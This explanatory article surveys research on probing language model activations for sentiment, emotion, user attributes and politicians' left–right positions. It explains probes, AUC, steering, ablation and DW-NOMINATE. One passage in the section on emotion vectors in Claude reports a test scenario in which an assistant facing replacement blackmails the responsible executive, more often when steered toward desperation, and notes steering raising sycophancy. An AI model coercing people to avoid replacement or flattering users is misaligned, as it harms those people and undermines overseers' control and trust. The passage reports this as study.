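# Probing language models for user sentiment and political perspective: what the studies show about how models represent people

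## How a probe reads a language model, and whose attributes it may be reading

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text by predicting one small piece at a time. To make each prediction, a model computes many thousands of intermediate numbers, most of which have no obvious meaning. Probing is a way to find out what information these numbers carry. A researcher collects texts with a known property, records the numbers while the model processes each text, and trains a simple classifier to predict the property from the numbers alone. Neuroscientists use a similar method to decode what an animal perceives from recordings of its brain cells.

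Researchers have used probes to recover the sentiment of a film review, the political position of a US senator whose statements a model was imitating, and the age, gender and social class of a chatbot's user. These results bear on how chatbots tailor their answers to people and whether they could exploit what they infer about someone. But the results are easy to overstate, because a successful probe supports a much narrower claim than "the model knows who its user is".

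### From text to activations

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In Mistral-7B, a small open model common in this research, the list has 4,096 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of 32 layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, give a simplified formula for the update at layer ℓ, which in words amounts to:

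stream after layer ℓ = stream after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + feed-forward output

Components called attention heads produce the attention output by moving information from earlier tokens to the current one. Mistral-7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in all. The feed-forward part works on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model compares the stream with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary and converts the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token.

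An activation, or hidden state, is the list of numbers that a model computes at a given layer and token. A message therefore has many activations, and the researcher must choose which to read. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) read 1,089 places in Mistral-7B for each prompt: 33 points along the residual stream, the 1,024 attention heads and the 32 feed-forward outputs. The choice of token matters as much as the choice of layer. Attention heads carry information only forward, so the activation at the first word of a message cannot reflect a mood that only becomes clear in the last.

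### The linear probe

Call the activation h. A linear probe multiplies each entry of h by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b. Mathematicians write this as w·h + b, where w is the list of weights. For a yes-or-no attribute, logistic regression squeezes the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

For a quantity, such as a position between left and right, the sum itself is the prediction, ŷ = w·h + b. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise

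Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ‖w‖²

The first term sums the squared errors over the training examples. The second penalises large weights, and the researcher chooses λ to set the strength of that penalty.

In an invented example, each activation has only two numbers, and training has given a probe for cheerfulness the weights w = (0.6, 0.8) and the constant b = −1. A message with the activation (2, 1) yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 − 1 = 1, which σ converts to a probability of about 0.73. A second message, with the activation (−1, 0.5), yields −1.2 and a probability of about 0.23. If w is drawn as an arrow on graph paper, the probe measures how far along that arrow each activation lies. Such an arrow is called a direction, which is a vector along which an attribute increases or decreases.

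The labels can come from human ratings, public records or the model itself, and their source determines what the probe measures. Kim and colleagues used a score based on voting records for 552 US politicians. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked the model multiple-choice questions about the user and used its answers as labels. They wanted to measure the revealed belief, the attribute a model assigns to a user, whether or not it is true. A probe could reproduce a model's guesses about gender almost perfectly while half of the guesses were wrong.

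Any serious test of a probe uses examples that were not in its training data, because a probe with 4,096 weights and a few hundred training examples can fit almost any labels, including random ones. Kim and colleagues split their politicians into two halves, trained on one, tested on the other, and then swapped them. They also retrained on randomly shuffled political scores, which gave a chance-level correlation of around 0.15. Searching many locations in a model for the best one can also inflate the correlation. When Robbani compared attention heads with survey data, the best of 1,024 heads could reach a correlation of 0.34 to 0.46 from noise alone, depending on which groups of people were involved.

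### Three scores

Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe gets right. It depends on the mix of examples. If nine in ten users in a dataset are men, a probe that always answers "man" scores 90%.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen example with the attribute gets a higher score than a randomly chosen example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose a probe scores two cheerful messages at 0.73 and 0.48, and two furious ones at 0.23 and 0.45. With a cut-off of 0.5, it gets three of the four right, an accuracy of 75%. But both cheerful messages score higher than both furious ones, so the AUC is 1.

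With many categories the two scores can drift far apart. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports a classifier that sorted stories into twelve emotions. It separated each emotion from the other eleven with a mean AUC of 0.84 to 0.88, yet it picked the right emotion only 41 to 51% of the time, against 8.3% for a uniform guess. (That classifier used no language model's activations at all, only averages of fixed word vectors.)

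To evaluate predictions of quantities, most of the political studies use Spearman correlation, which ranks the examples by predicted value and by true value and measures how well the two rankings agree. It runs from −1 for reversed order through 0 for no relation to 1 for identical order, and it ignores the distances between values. When Kim and colleagues cubed the political scores, which leaves their order intact, the best rank correlations stayed close to 0.84, while the share of variance that the probes explained fell from about 0.8 to 0.6. A high Spearman correlation therefore means that a probe ranks politicians in roughly the right order, but it gives little information about how far apart they are.

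### Steering and ablation

Researchers can also use a direction to change activations. In steering, they add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model generates text, and see how the output changes. In the small example, adding 2 × (0.6, 0.8) to the first message's activation (2, 1) gives (3.2, 2.6), and the probe's output rises from 0.73 to 0.95. That rise follows from the arithmetic, so only the text the model then writes is evidence about the model. Kim and colleagues scaled their additions to the usual spread of each head's activations, and found that adding too much made the text incoherent. Adding a random direction of the same size is a useful control. In Holmov and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, random directions changed 13% of the model's answers about its user, and the directions from their method changed 78%.

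Ablation removes the component of an activation that lies along a direction. The activation (2, 1) has a component of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 along w, which has length 1. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6). The probe now returns σ(−1), about 0.27, for this and every other ablated message, so it can no longer tell them apart. The second message, (−1, 0.5), becomes (−0.88, 0.66), which still points in the opposite direction from the first. If cheerful and furious messages generally differed like this after ablation, a newly trained probe could separate them, so ablating one direction need not erase an attribute.

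### The hypothesis that concepts are directions

Researchers prefer linear probes partly because a more flexible classifier might compute the attribute itself, and partly because of the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls a representation linear if its features, the properties of the input that a network encodes, correspond to directions in activation space. A network can encode more features than the space has dimensions, because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions. These features interfere with each other somewhat, so a push along one direction can disturb others.

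*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence against the strong form. It found that Mistral 7B represents the days of the week in a circle and uses the circle to calculate with days. A single direction can't capture this circle because it gives some different days the same value. For example, Tuesday and Sunday land on the same point when projected onto the line from the centre through Monday. Two linear readings together can still recover the circle, because it lies in a plane.

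The weak form, by contrast, is almost impossible to refute, since a defender can always reply that a feature that failed the test was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to name the model, the layer, the feature and the data. Their best example, a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, shows that a probe may score poorly because the researcher labelled the wrong feature. Linear probes for black and white pieces reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%.

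Researchers test linearity by comparing a linear probe with a non-linear one. On Llama-2-7b-chat, Kim and colleagues' best linear probe for political position reached a rank correlation of 0.854, and their best non-linear probe reached 0.855. This is good evidence for a left–right direction in this model and for these politicians. The result may not hold for a country with five parties, where, as Kim and colleagues point out, ideology might have several extremes instead of two.

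### Five possible bearers of an attribute

A probe computes a number from a model's activation, but the number does not show whose attribute it measures. The attribute may belong to the text, since a review can be negative whatever its writer feels. It may belong to the author, such as a novelist who is calm while writing a character's furious letter. It may also belong to a character or public figure whom the model is imitating. Kim and colleagues, for example, prompted models for a statement by a named politician who took no part in the conversation.

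The fourth candidate is the user. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues report linear directions in several open chatbots that correspond to inferences about the user. They call these collectively a "User Model". More generally, a user model is whatever a language model encodes about the person it is talking to. The fifth candidate is the assistant, the persona the chatbot answers as.

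Now let a cheerful user paste in a furious letter from a conservative uncle and ask for a polite reply to send back.

| Bearer | Mood | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| The letter | furious | conservative |
| Its author, the uncle | furious when he wrote it | conservative |
| The voice the model imitates in the reply | polite | open |
| The user | cheerful | unknown |
| The assistant | helpful, perhaps warm | none stated |

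Suppose a user pastes in a long letter that someone else wrote and adds one line of their own, and a probe for the user's politics returns "conservative". If the researcher averaged activations over the whole message, the result mostly reflects the letter. The training data may also be at fault. If every training example came from people stating their own views, the politics of the text, its author and the user always matched, so the probe could not learn to tell them apart.

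It is also hard to tell whose emotion a probe is reading. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, computed directions for 171 emotions in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote messages in which the user's emotion differed from the one expected in the answer, then measured the directions at the end of the message and at the colon after "Assistant", just before the answer begins. The two sets of readings barely correlated (0.11), but the readings at the colon predicted the emotional tone of the answer well (a correlation of 0.87). So the same direction can track the user's emotion at one token and the assistant's a few tokens later.

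In another of their experiments, the text described two people with different emotions, and a later mention of one person reactivated the direction for that person's emotion in the model's later layers. The word "him" in "How do I answer him nicely?" could therefore reactivate the direction for the uncle's anger, even though the user's own sentence is cheerful. This means a probe applied only to the user's words may still pick up someone else's emotion.

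Sofroniew and colleagues also had a model write dialogues in which the two speakers' emotions varied independently. They found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and another, nearly perpendicular, for the other speaker's. Neither set was specific to the human or the assistant, and generic characters produced the same pattern. This resembles the Othello result, because the model separates the current speaker from the other speaker rather than the user from the assistant. The experiment had only two speakers, so it doesn't show how a model represents the emotions of a third person whose letter appears in the user's turn.

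To test whose attributes a probe is reading, a study can change one possible source and hold the others fixed. If a user shares a letter from a conservative uncle, the study can keep the letter but make the user gloomy, or keep the user but replace the uncle with a liberal aunt. If the probe's output changes with the relative, it does not measure the user. To separate the letter's views from its author's, the study can have the user add that a left-wing comedian wrote the letter as a parody.

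### Decodable, represented, about the user, used

Getting from a good probe score to the conclusion that a chatbot treats people according to their politics requires four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

The attribute must be decodable, meaning that a probe predicts it on held-out examples better than chance. The wording of the input alone may be enough to beat chance, so *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares probes with a floor, the score that a predictor reaches from the input without the model's activations.

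Saying that a model represents an attribute is a stronger claim than saying that a probe can decode it. It means that the model has inferred the attribute and holds it in a form that stays stable when wording and topic change. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), which recovered the locations of places and the dates of events, acknowledges the difference by saying that such features are represented linearly "or at the very least are linearly decodable". Philosophers disagree about what else representation requires. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), the philosopher Harding requires that the system use the information for a task and that the representation be capable of error; the paper itself drops the second condition. Errors can still suggest that a model inferred an attribute. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations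 emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, found that models encode attributes stereotypically associated with a person's name or occupation. If a model encodes a female engineer as a man, it did not copy that from her message. This evidence is not conclusive, because a probe that only detected the word "engineer" would make the same mistake.

Next, the attribute must be about the user, which the uncle's letter shows is hard to establish. Finally, the model must use it. Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation from using it, and a model can do the first without the second. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed that probes can recover a linguistic property even from models that cannot use it for their task. In a case closer to chatbot use, *It's How You Ask* (2026) found that the gender of the name at the end of a message could be decoded from a small Llama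 model's activations, yet the name had no effect on the answers. Gender-associated phrasing could also be decoded, and it did change the answers.

A more faithful representation also doesn't guarantee that the model uses it more. Robbani measured how faithfully Mistral-7B arranges demographic groups by checking whether groups that lie far apart in the activations also differ in their answers to real surveys. The arrangement was often faithful, but replacing the whole demographic identity in a prompt changed the model's predicted survey answers by less than 2% of their error. The clearest causal effect appeared in one of the groupings that the model arranged least faithfully.

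## Sentiment and emotion: what the model tracks as it reads

The earliest of these studies looked for feeling in text. "Feeling" can mean sentiment, emotion or mood. Sentiment is how favourable or unfavourable a text is about its subject. An emotion, such as fear or pride, is more specific and is usually about something, such as a diagnosis or a daughter's exam results. A mood lasts longer and need not be about anything, so a person in a gloomy mood can still write a cheerful sentence. Psychologists often place emotions on two scales, valence (from unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (from subdued to intense). Rage and grief are both unpleasant, but rage has higher arousal.

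The researchers discussed here measured sentiment and emotion in text. Their labels came from ratings of reviews, from instructions to a model to write about a given emotion, or from a model's classification of Reddit comments. None of them asked real users how they felt. The closest they came to studying mood was testing whether a model keeps track of a speaker's emotion after the conversation has moved on.

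### From one neuron to one direction

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) describes a network trained at OpenAI on 82 million Amazon reviews to predict the next byte of text, which is roughly the next character. The network was recurrent, meaning that it processed the text in order and stored information about what it had read in 4,096 units, whose values it updated after every byte. The training data did not label reviews as favourable or unfavourable. The researchers then trained a logistic regression on the units to classify film reviews, inspected the weights, and found a single unit that corresponded to sentiment. A threshold on this "sentiment neuron" classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096 units.

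The unit also affected what the network wrote. When Radford and colleagues fixed its value at +1, the network generated favourable reviews. At −1, it generated mostly unfavourable ones, with an occasional positive sentence. They suggested that the network had learned sentiment because it helps to predict what a reviewer will write next. The unit's value rose and fell from passage to passage within a review, and they describe it as an estimate of "local sentiment". The network did relatively worse on long documents, probably because it focused on the last few sentences. Although the network had to carry its memory forward in one running summary, its sentiment estimate mostly followed recent text.

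Today's chatbots use transformers, which keep the activations of every earlier token and consult them through attention heads. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for sentiment in two families of small transformers, GPT-2 and Pythia. They filled a template, "I thought this movie was ...", with positive or negative adjectives and recorded the activation at the adjective. One of their five methods simply subtracts one average from the other:

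sentiment direction = mean activation at positive adjectives − mean activation at negative adjectives

The other methods included logistic regression and a clustering algorithm that did not use the labels. All five methods gave similar directions, with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A random direction had a similarity of at most 0.02 with any of them.

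The direction responds to phrases as well as to single words. Across 27 sentences with a negation, such as "Don't doubt it", the reading at the negated word changed sign between the first and tenth layers of GPT-2 in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the method.

### Sentiment at commas and names

To find out where a model keeps this information, Tigges and colleagues wrote short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them. Both are invited to a gala, and the story stops at "John feels very". Pythia-2.8b, the largest model they used, had to continue with "excited" or "nervous". Some attention heads at the end of the story attended directly to "loves" or "hates", but the important heads attended mainly to the comma after the phrase about John. They copied this information to the second mention of John's name and to the word "feels", and later heads read it from there.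 The researchers call this gathering of sentiment at neutral tokens "summarisation".

They tested it by swapping in activations from a story with the opposite preferences, while keeping fixed which tokens each attention head attended to. Swapping only the commas cut the model's margin for the right answer by 37%. Swapping only the words before them, which the commas summarised, cut it by 38%. Punctuation mattered more over longer distances. With no added text, the full stop at the end of each statement had 0.29 times the effect of the statement itself. After 22 tokens of irrelevant text about hats and bicycles, it had 1.15 times the effect.

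Tigges and colleagues tested ablation on real film reviews, keeping only those that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Ablating the sentiment direction at every token and layer reduced accuracy to 62%. Since guessing would give 50%, the model lost 76% of its accuracy above chance (38 of 50 points). Ablating random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%. Ablating the sentiment direction at the commas alone lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half of the full loss, although the researchers had not chosen reviews whose commas followed a judgement.

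These ablations are strong evidence that the model uses the direction, but the direction came from a method that searches for whatever changes the model's answers most, and the researchers warn that this method may overfit. In a related test on Pythia-1.4b, swapping the value along such a direction flipped 53.5% of the answers about real reviews, while swapping it along the direction from ordinary logistic regression flipped 16.8%. So a probe can find roughly the right direction and still miss much of what the model uses. Tigges and colleagues also suspected that closer inspection would split their single direction into more specific ones.

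### Emotion vectors in Claude

Sentiment puts a furious letter and a heartbroken one at the same end of one scale. The 171 directions that Sofroniew and colleagues computed in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they call emotion vectors, can tell them apart. To build them, the researchers had the model write 12 short stories for every combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, such as a tenant who receives an eviction notice. The instructions banned the emotion's name and its direct synonyms. The researchers then ran the model on the stories and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent:

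emotion vector = mean activation for that emotion's stories − mean activation across all emotions

They also recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and removed the main directions of variation in those activations from every vector, since this variation has little to do with emotion. Each vector makes words that fit its emotion more likely when the model generates text. The "desperate" vector, for example, makes "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely. Across the 45 emotions with human ratings, the vectors' main axis of variation correlated with valence at 0.81, and the next axis with arousal at 0.66.

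The valence axis also appears in other models. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports peak valence correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 in two small open models. Its arousal correlations depended on which model had written the stories, peaking at 0.21 or less with one set and above 0.40 with the other. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B without chatbot training and found a valence correlation of 0.72, so the arrangement of emotions does not come from training a model to talk to users.

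This geometry is also weak evidence that a model understands what it reads. Hollowell found much of the same arrangement in the fixed vectors that Gemma assigns to tokens before any layer processes them, where the correlation with valence was already 0.48. Sofroniew and colleagues expected something like this and treat the geometry as a sanity check.

### The Tylenol test

A harder test changes a message's meaning while keeping its wording almost the same. Sofroniew and colleagues varied the dose in "I just took X mg of tylenol for my back pain" from safe to dangerous. The readings just before the reply changed with the dose, which would not have happened if the readings reflected only emotional words.

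In another version, the user says they feel great, have no pain left and want more Tylenol. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 mg did not clearly change the "terrified" vector's activity in the early layers but increased it in later layers, even within the user's own message. The vector tracks how alarming the situation is, so a monitor that treated it as a measure of the user's feelings would wrongly report that this user is terrified.

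The same change from early to late layers appears with negation. At the emotion word, the emotion's vector was about equally active in early layers whether the sentence described "feeling" or "not feeling" the emotion. By the late layers, its activation had dropped almost to zero for the negated sentence but stayed high for the other. Early layers seem to represent the word itself, and later layers its meaning in the sentence.

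The vectors also influence behaviour. In one test scenario, an assistant that is about to be replaced can blackmail the executive responsible. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 22% of runs. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and steering with "calm" reduced it to zero. In other conversations, steering with "happy", "loving" or "calm" increased sycophancy. These experiments concern the emotion with which the assistant acts, so they do not show that the model responds to a record of the user's emotion.

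### The user's emotion and the reply's

The near-zero correlation that Sofroniew and colleagues found between the readings for user and assistant comes from eight messages. In one, the user has put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency, and in another, the user is delighted to learn that honey never spoils. The researchers let the model write 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the readings over those tokens. This average correlated at 0.59 with the reading at the full stop ending the user's statement and at 0.87 with the reading at the colon before the reply. The user's emotion therefore carries over into the reply to some extent, but the reading at the colon predicts the reply's tone much better. In all eight cases the "loving" vector rose at the colon, even when the user had called the previous answer a waste of time.

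These token-by-token results come from only eight messages, and nobody outside Anthropic has reproduced them. Hollowell ran a similar test on Gemma, taking readings at the last token of each of twelve emotional messages. The intended vector never had the highest raw reading. Rescaling the readings recovered much of the pattern, but Hollowell introduced that step after seeing the failure and does not count it as a result. The test used the user's last token, which is also the weaker position in Claude, and a model that had not been trained as an assistant.

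Hollowell also found that a vector's value at a single token can be misleading. At least 52% of Gemma's vectors reached their highest value on a token with no conceptual content, such as a placeholder for a name in an anonymised chat. Even in documents that contained the word for the emotion, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. The vectors still identified emotional passages reliably, so averaging over a passage is safer than relying on one token.

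Sofroniew and colleagues found two sets of emotion directions in dialogues, one for the current speaker and one for the other speaker. Vectors built from stories resemble the current speaker's set. A researcher who applies these vectors to the assistant's reply is therefore reading the assistant's emotion, and needs the other speaker's set to look for the user's.

Steering showed how the two sets of vectors differ. The researchers gave Claude the message "Hi, Claude." and added a vector from one set or the other while it answered. With the current speaker's "afraid", Claude said it didn't know what to do and asked for help. With the other speaker's "afraid", it told the user that they were safe. With the other speaker's "angry", it apologised. Some of the outputs were incoherent, but the similarities between vectors fit these results. The current speaker's vectors closest to the other speaker's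 "angry" are "sorry", "guilty" and "docile". The other speaker's vectors therefore seem to combine what that person feels with how one might respond. That is useful for writing a reply, but it means the vectors don't measure the user's emotion alone.

### The search for a lasting state

A model could do all of this without keeping a running record of a speaker's emotion that stays active even when the speaker talks about an unrelated topic, such as tax returns. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for such a record. They assembled conversations that open with a preamble stating how a character feels, then had the character speak under five conditions. They trained a logistic regression on the activations at the character's turns to pick out the right emotion from 15, and tested it on a held-out tenth of the data, where guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

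| What the character does after the preamble | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion | 71% |
| Hides it behind another emotion | 76% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 39% |
| Tells a story whose characters feel something else | 76% |
| Discusses another person's emotion | 83% |

Despite these good scores, the researchers concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. When they ran it over a large collection of ordinary documents, its readings were very low, and the passages with the highest readings contained little discernible emotion.

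The held-out test could not reveal this because its dialogues came from the same prompts and would share the same quirks. The table offers a clue to what the probe had learned. In four of the conditions, the model writing the character's words had been told the character's true emotion, so that emotion could affect the wording even where the instructions said to hide it. The neutral-topic condition instead used existing unemotional conversations, with only a new preamble generated. The character's words could not reveal the emotion there, and accuracy was about half as high, though still well above chance. But the preamble names the emotion, and attention heads can carry that information to later tokens.

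The vectors built from stories do better on ordinary text, at least in Gemma. Hollowell found that each of the 171 vectors was more active on its own stories than on ordinary documents, by at least one standard deviation and typically by two. Some of this gap is inevitable because the vectors come from those stories. But the ordinary passages that activated the vectors most also matched their emotions, unlike the top passages for the lasting-state probe.

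Sofroniew and colleagues built vectors from dialogues in which a character hides an emotion. These vectors became active when somebody denied an emotion that the context implied, for instance by saying "I am not angry". Steering suggested that the vectors represent the act of covering up an emotion rather than a concealed inner state, since the vector for hidden sadness made a grieving character say he was fine. The researchers therefore call them emotion deflection vectors.

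The search failed, but a lasting record may still exist in a form that a linear probe cannot read. The model may also work without one, because attention heads can retrieve the relevant information from earlier tokens when it is needed.

### Traces that last for hundreds of tokens

Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, seem at first to have found what Sofroniew and colleagues could not. They collected about 400,000 short texts in the style of Reddit comments and had a model label each with one of six emotions or as neutral. They gave texts of this kind to two chat models, Qwen3-4B and LLaMA 3.2-3B, which wrote replies of up to 512 tokens. They used a probe to recover the user's emotion from the activation at a single token of the reply, and this still worked hundreds of tokens in. Anger and fear remained detectable longest, while joy and surprise faded quickly.

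The two findings are compatible, mainly because the probes were applied to different text. Zhang and Zhong probed the assistant's reply, which is a response to the user's emotion. Someone who saw only an apology and soothing advice could guess that the user had been angry. The researchers explain the persistence of anger similarly, saying that the assistant stays calm and sympathetic for a long time. They report no comparison with a classifier that uses only the words of the reply, so it is unclear how much the activations add.

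Their probe was also more flexible. It was non-linear and received the token's position in the reply along with the activation, so it could use one pattern at token 10 and a quite different one at token 300, and succeed even if no single signal persisted between them. Zhang and Zhong tested it on the same kind of material they had trained it on, and the lasting-state probe for Claude had also done well when tested that way. Each conversation consisted of one message and one reply. The user had no later message in which to show a change of mood, so a trace of the first message would look the same as an up-to-date record of the user's mood.

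A cleaner experiment would put the same prewritten reply after an angry message and after a cheerful one, then try to decode the emotion from the reply's tokens. Sofroniew and colleagues ran a small, similar test within a single message. A user says that their marriage has been going either really well or really badly, then says, in identical words, that they are planning an anniversary party. In late layers, activation of the "happy" vector differed between the two versions at the start of the shared sentence, and a small difference persisted through the rest of it. The difference became large at the colon before the reply, where the state of the marriage matters again.

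We would expect that pattern if the model looks up an emotion when it is needed, as it seems to do when a text mentions a person again. A faint trace does reach the words in between, but a transformer has little need to copy a speaker's emotion into every later token, because the earlier activations stay available. In the stories about John, a comma holds the information until a later token uses it. So the model does store the emotion in a sense, at the places where the text expressed it.

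On this evidence, a model represents the emotion that matters at the current point in the text and can attribute it to a particular speaker. None of these researchers found a stored record of the user's mood that the model updates from message to message. To track a user's mood, a developer would have to take readings from the user's messages and combine them over the conversation. The Tylenol example shows that even those readings may reflect the situation rather than the person.

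## Political perspective: the positions of speakers the model imitates

A politician's position between left and right usually lasts for years, unlike a speaker's mood, which can change within a paragraph. Political scientists publish numerical scores for these positions, and Kim and colleagues used them to look for a left–right direction in language models. Other researchers have since applied their method to the European Parliament and to photographs, and some have asked whether one direction is enough to represent political perspective. Nearly all the people in these studies are public figures whom a model imitates or recognises, and none of the studies examines how models represent the user's politics.

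### How votes become a score

The numbers come from DW-NOMINATE, a method that computes lawmakers' ideological positions from their recorded votes. It places each lawmaker in a space with few dimensions and adjusts the positions until they reproduce the votes as closely as possible. Lawmakers who vote together end up close to each other. If Ann and Carla always oppose each other, and Bob sides with Ann on eight bills and with Carla on two, Bob's position will be between theirs, nearer to Ann's. The calculation doesn't use the content of the bills, so political scientists have to interpret the positions afterwards.

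In the US Congress, the first dimension is read as a scale from liberal (−1) to conservative (1). It explains 83% of the variation in votes, according to Kim and colleagues' conference slides. Voteview (2009), the project that publishes the scores, says a second dimension was needed half a century earlier because lawmakers also divided over civil rights for African Americans.

Votes are an imperfect guide to ideology. *Do the coordinates represent ideology?* notes that parties influence how their members vote. A left-wing Democrat may also vote with the Republicans against a bill because it does too little, and Voteview explains that NOMINATE treats this as a conservative vote. *Why roll call votes don't always reveal what lawmakers believe*, from the University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy, reports that standard methods ranked Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and her allies, the "Squad",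 between the 56th and 187th most liberal members of the House. A method that allowed for protest votes placed them among the most liberal members of Congress. The scores separate the parties well but can put members of the same party in the wrong order.

### One prompt for each of 552 politicians

Kim and colleagues used the scores of 552 politicians in office during the 116th Congress (2019 to 2021): 449 members of the House, 102 senators and the president. They asked the model for a statement by each politician and started its answer with "In 2019, [name] said that". Only the name differed between prompts. They recorded the activations at this point, before the model had written any of the statement.

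The prompts contain no information about the person making the request, so whatever the probes recover is about the politician. A left-wing student and a right-wing speechwriter could both ask for a statement by the conservative senator Rand Paul, and if their prompts were identical, the activations would be too.

The three models, Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b, each have about 7 billion parameters. Vicuna is a further-trained version of Llama 2, so these are not three independent cases, but the researchers found a similar pattern in the smaller Gemma-2-2b. They trained a separate ridge regression on each of a model's 1,024 attention heads and tested it on politicians left out of its training data. They also averaged the predictions from the 32 best heads. The table gives Spearman correlations.

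| Test | Llama 2 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single head, linear probe | 0.854 | 0.846 | 0.861 |
| Best single head, non-linear probe | 0.855 | 0.838 | 0.872 |
| Average of the 32 best heads | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.885 |
| Best single head, shuffled scores | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.156 |
| News outlets, using the 32 heads without retraining | 0.798 | 0.764 | 0.720 |

The non-linear probe did slightly better than the linear one on Vicuna and slightly worse on Mistral, so flexibility brought no consistent benefit. Shuffled labels produced low scores, which shows that picking the best of 1,024 heads cannot explain the result. The researchers also replaced each score y with sin(10y), which changes the order of the politicians. The best correlations dropped to between 0.53 and 0.56, so the probes could not fit every systematic label equally well.

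The information was also spread across many heads in the middle layers, each of which reached about 0.8 on its own. In Llama 2, averaging the best 512 heads, half of the total, still gave 0.848.

### What party alone would score

These correlations do not by themselves show that the models place politicians on a graded scale, because knowing only each politician's party would be enough to produce high correlations. The two parties in Congress are roughly equal in size, and their scores hardly overlap. In the Senate of the 116th Congress they did not overlap at all, as Wu, Nagler and colleagues report in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions* (2023).

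The calculation is short. Put the politicians in order and stretch their ranks over a line from 0 to 1, with Democrats filling the left half and Republicans the right. Ranks spread evenly over this line have a variance of 1/12. A predictor that knows only the party gives every Democrat the middle rank of the left half, 1/4, and every Republican 3/4. Each prediction lies 1/4 from the centre, so the variance of the predictions is 1/16. The covariance between true and predicted ranks is also 1/16, because the true ranks in each party average 1/4 and 3/4. The Spearman correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances:

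ρ = (1/16) / √(1/12 × 1/16) = √3/2 ≈ 0.87

This is higher than the result of the best single-head linear probe in any of the three models, and about as high as the 32-head averages. A predictor that ignores degree, giving a moderate Republican the same score as a radical one, could match the headline result.

A real probe differs from this predictor in one respect, because it gives almost every politician a slightly different number. If it separated the parties perfectly but ordered the members of each party at random, its predicted ranks would have the full variance of 1/12, and the correlation would be (1/16)/(1/12) = 0.75. The probes did better than that. For a probe that separates two equal parties perfectly, the total works out as

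ρ = 0.75 + 0.25 × (average rank correlation within the parties)

On that assumption, Llama 2's 0.854 implies a correlation of about 0.4 within the parties, and Vicuna's 0.885 implies about 0.5. So the probes probably captured some of the ordering of politicians within each party, but much less than the overall figures suggest. Some of this ordering could come from other things the model associates with a name, such as a politician's home state, if these correlate with voting.

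Computing the correlation separately for Democrats and for Republicans would test whether the probe tracks positions on a political scale or only separates the two parties. Kim and colleagues don't report those figures in the paper or its appendix. Their comparison with non-linear probes does not settle the question, because a linear probe can do either just as easily.

Better evidence for a graded scale comes from asking models directly. O'Hagan and Schein (2023), in *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, had GPT-3.5 assign left–right scores to the senators of an earlier Congress. The scores correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.97 overall, and at 0.83 and 0.72 within the two parties. They acknowledge that much of the overall correlation comes from the easy separation of the parties. Wu and colleagues asked ChatGPT which of two senators was more conservative, for all 5,151 pairs, and built a scale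 from the answers. That scale correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.967 overall, 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans.

These models' answers clearly reflect more than party, but a model can combine many facts to produce an answer without storing them along one direction. *Ideology as a Problem* (2026) examined activations in Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and found that left, centre and right texts fell in roughly that order along one direction, both for the economy and for globalisation. This is some evidence for a scale with a middle, but three coarse categories of text provide little evidence about whether a model can rank one Republican senator against another.

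### Memorised scores, reputations and perspectives

DW-NOMINATE scores are public, so the models probably saw them in training. Since the prompt contains little besides a name, a probe might just recover a score the model memorised. Kim and colleagues raise this objection and offer two replies.

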